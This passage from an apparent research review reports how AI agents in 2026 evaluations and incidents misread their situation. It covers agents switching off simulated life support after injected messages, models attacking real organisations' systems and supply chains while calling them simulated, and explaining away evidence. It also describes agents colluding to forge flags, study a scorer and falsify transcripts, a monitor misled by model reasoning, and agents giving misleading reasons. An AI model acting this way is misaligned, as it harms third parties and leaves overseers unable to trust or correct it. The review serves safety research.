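Researchers can tell whether these methods work because they know the answers in advance. Roger and colleagues knew which vaults were empty, and Sheshadri and colleagues knew which behaviour each model had. *MechELK* (2026) includes tests on models that had learned to answer factual questions incorrectly while retaining the correct answers, which are what its method should recover. If a model acquired an objective through ordinary training, nobody would have a correct description of it to compare with an auditor's guess.

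Planting a behaviour can also make it easier to find. For EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, researchers trained detectors to notice when a model was behaving abnormally. A detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob", so EleutherAI made the task harder by using many different names. In AuditBench, having the model continue raw text revealed the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, but the overall figures imply a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. The method may have worked so well on the document-trained models partly because it led them to reproduce the kind of text they had learned from. An objective that emerged from millions of ratings would not have been learned from such documents.

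Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations, whereas a natural objective may be more spread out. They also didn't remove the original model's own quirks, so an investigator could find a real problem and still fail the test because it wasn't the planted one. In a real audit, that discovery might be the most important result. The tester would then have to test it as a hypothesis by changing the agent's situation and watching what it does, and those checks would have the usual limits of behavioural tests.

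## Test runs and incidents in which agents misread their situation or task

If an agent can tell that its situation is artificial, a tester learns little by changing the situation and watching what the agent does. Agents can also mistake real situations for artificial ones. In 2026, some agents broke into real computer systems that they thought were simulated.

### What gives a simulation away

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. The main question was whether a message attached to the incoming data could persuade an agent to switch the equipment off. In early runs, agents worked out that the habitat wasn't real. They had noticed, among other things, that

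- every equipment reading was zero on the first shift, because the simulated plant had never run;
- sensor times counted up from zero instead of giving dates;
- the crew had placeholder names;
- two readings in a row carried the same time;
- the sensor names and reporting format matched a known simulator.

One agent also opened files outside its workspace that labelled the message as test material. Habdank corrected these flaws, for instance by running the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over and by giving the crew the names of living astronauts. Afterwards, only three of the agents' reports across 672 runs contained words such as "simulation", and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three.

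The reasoning that some models write before acting differed from their reports. Grok 4.7 used such a word in its reasoning before the message arrived in 54 of 72 runs, or 75%. The share was 34% for GPT-6 Luna, 20% for GPT-6 Sol, 8% for Grok 4.6 and 3% for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who read only the reports would have thought the simulation convincing. Counting words is a rough measure, since an agent can recognise a simulation without writing that down, and several models in the study returned no reasoning.

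Whether Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation didn't predict what it would do. When the message came through a channel it had been told to trust, it switched off life support in all six runs, after mentioning a simulation in five. When the same text came from a supposed peer, it again mentioned a simulation in five of six runs but never switched anything off.

Agents also suspect tests in less dramatic settings. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents dividing up work in a simulated office often wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Such suspicions can become more common during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. When a measure like this counts written remarks, it can rise because a model suspects tests more often or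 because it writes down more of its suspicions.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports how researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does when it gets stuck. They gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a particular machine on a private network. Most runs began with notes showing that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would attack outsiders, for example by tampering with public software that the target might later install. Other language models simulated the output of every command, so no real system was at risk. The researchers had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

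Astra tried to place malicious code in an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Many runs used up their budget before getting that far, so longer runs might have produced higher figures. But the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

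Part of the problem was how Astra read its instructions. These listed the networks it could attack, and the internet wasn't among them, but they didn't say everything else was off limits. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it reached that stage in 4 of 49 runs.

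In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. Astra always got the same automated reply, so the reply carried no information, like the backup message that always appears. It told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

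Within a single run, Astra could also describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects of its actions as real in any case, but it didn't always do so. Some of the flaws it found in the simulation were genuine, such as a bug in a web page, but it was mistaken about others. It once decided that a 64-character code was fake because it thought the code had only 63 characters.

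Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the unsanctioned actions. It may also explain part of the increase from one model to the next, because Astra seemed to write about simulations more than its predecessors did, but they can't say how much. They still consider the behaviour concerning because Astra often attacked while very unsure whether its target was real, and its remarks about simulations may have been excuses instead of causes. They also point out that Astra broke the rules of the exercise, which is true even if it knew it was in a simulation. That shows that the model didn't follow its instructions, but not that it would harm real people.

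### How sure an agent needs to be

An agent that is unsure whether a target is real can still work out what to do. Suppose an action earns 10 in a simulation and costs 1,000 in reality. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, the action is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should leave the target alone, even though it is 95% sure that no one would be harmed. Acting makes sense only if the chance that the target is real is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%. A check that showed whether the target was real would be worth up to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the agent could then act only in the simulation.

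A tester can use the same calculation to interpret an agent's actions. An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation can attack without showing any disregard for real people. If it attacks after estimating a 5% chance that the situation is real, then either it values the harm at less than 190, or it isn't basing its choice on the estimate it wrote down.

### What Anthropic's models were told and what they concluded

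Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. But the environment was connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

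Three models drew different conclusions from what they saw:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the answer on its assigned target, and came across a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software in a public library. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. Its reasons included the date, 2026, and the fact that it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for websites' identities. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
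- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising the company's name.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, the second meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on.

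Some of the evidence comes from replays, in which Anthropic's researchers edited what a model had seen, ran it again from that point and compared its behaviour. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It dropped its original plan only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

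In another replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called that estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, though it had received no new evidence. With the stakes in the example above, even a 1% chance that the target was real would have made the action not worth the risk.

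Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled outputs as real after only 1% of its actions. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not been told that the environment was a simulation. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change its mind, but enough evidence should still change it. If it starts with a 5% chance that the internet is real, then sees five independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its estimate should rise to about 63% (from odds of 1:19 to 32:19). An agent that dismisses each sign as part of a well-designed simulation would stay at 5%.

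Opus 4.7 had misread its task, not its situation. In replays, further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system, from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in most of those replays the model viewed the system without changing anything. A direct instruction that access was prohibited cut it to zero. Better evidence about reality might help a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation, but Opus 4.7 needed to be told more clearly what it was permitted to do.

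The research model's decision to stop had looked reassuring in July, particularly because the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten further actions only 5.5% of the time. It did much better when told that it could end a task without penalty if the environment had made it impossible, and it did so in every replay that began when its target disappeared. In the coding experiments, some agents also took far fewer shortcuts when they could stop and ask for help.

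In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead its overseers. An Anthropic AI monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

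### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

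Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some stuck agents noticed traces of others in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

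They could probably have submitted these flags and passed. But they had concluded from a paper describing the evaluation that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of the agents joined, grew out of this work. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

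An agent that pursues a score benefits from learning how the scorer works, just as an assistant that wants to help benefits from a user's answer. But the agent uses the information to raise its score rather than to help someone, and in this case getting it harmed other people. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, so they don't seem to have misunderstood the limits of their task.

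The agents cheated even though they believed someone would read their transcripts, and that belief led them to study how to alter them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the investigators were working partly from records that the agents had tampered with. They also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the agents' communication was missing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

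### Comparing the incidents with the simulations

The incidents show that agents can do serious damage outside a laboratory when they misread their situation, their permissions or how they will be scored, but they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 runs include every run in which the model could have reached the internet, not only those in which its task had become impossible. The review also missed the fourth incident.

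Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules, and ran each model through it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't estimate the risk to ordinary users, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke such actions and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The evaluations also ran without the filters that would protect ordinary users. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

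No single cause explains the incidents either. The Anthropic cases involved an open connection, a false statement that there was none, and instructions that set no limits. In most of them the model had also run out of legitimate ways to finish the task. Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Mythos 5's training also lacked some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, and Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. It looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's technical account, dates the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before it. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

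In both the simulations and the incidents, agents went furthest when they had no permitted way to succeed, and explicit limits restrained them more reliably than hints. Some agents in both also explained away evidence against what they were doing. This happened outside hacking exercises too. In the simulated office that Taraz and colleagues built, some agents had a confidential reason to prefer one task over another. Of the 135 agents that used openly available models and pursued this preference, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim wasn't false.

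The evidence is mixed on whether agents need to believe a target is fake before they will attack it. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had described as real. Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets that it had called probably real. These were different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they mean that convincing an agent its surroundings are real may not be enough to stop it.

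Unsanctioned attacks became more common across the three OpenAI models that Souly and colleagues tested, but were less common in Anthropic's two newest large models than in Mythos 5. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that such training can make this kind of attack more likely, but doesn't show that it caused the real attack. The simulation offered an easy route and ready-made notes from other agents, while the OpenAI agents in the real attack had to find each other and work out the attack together over several days.
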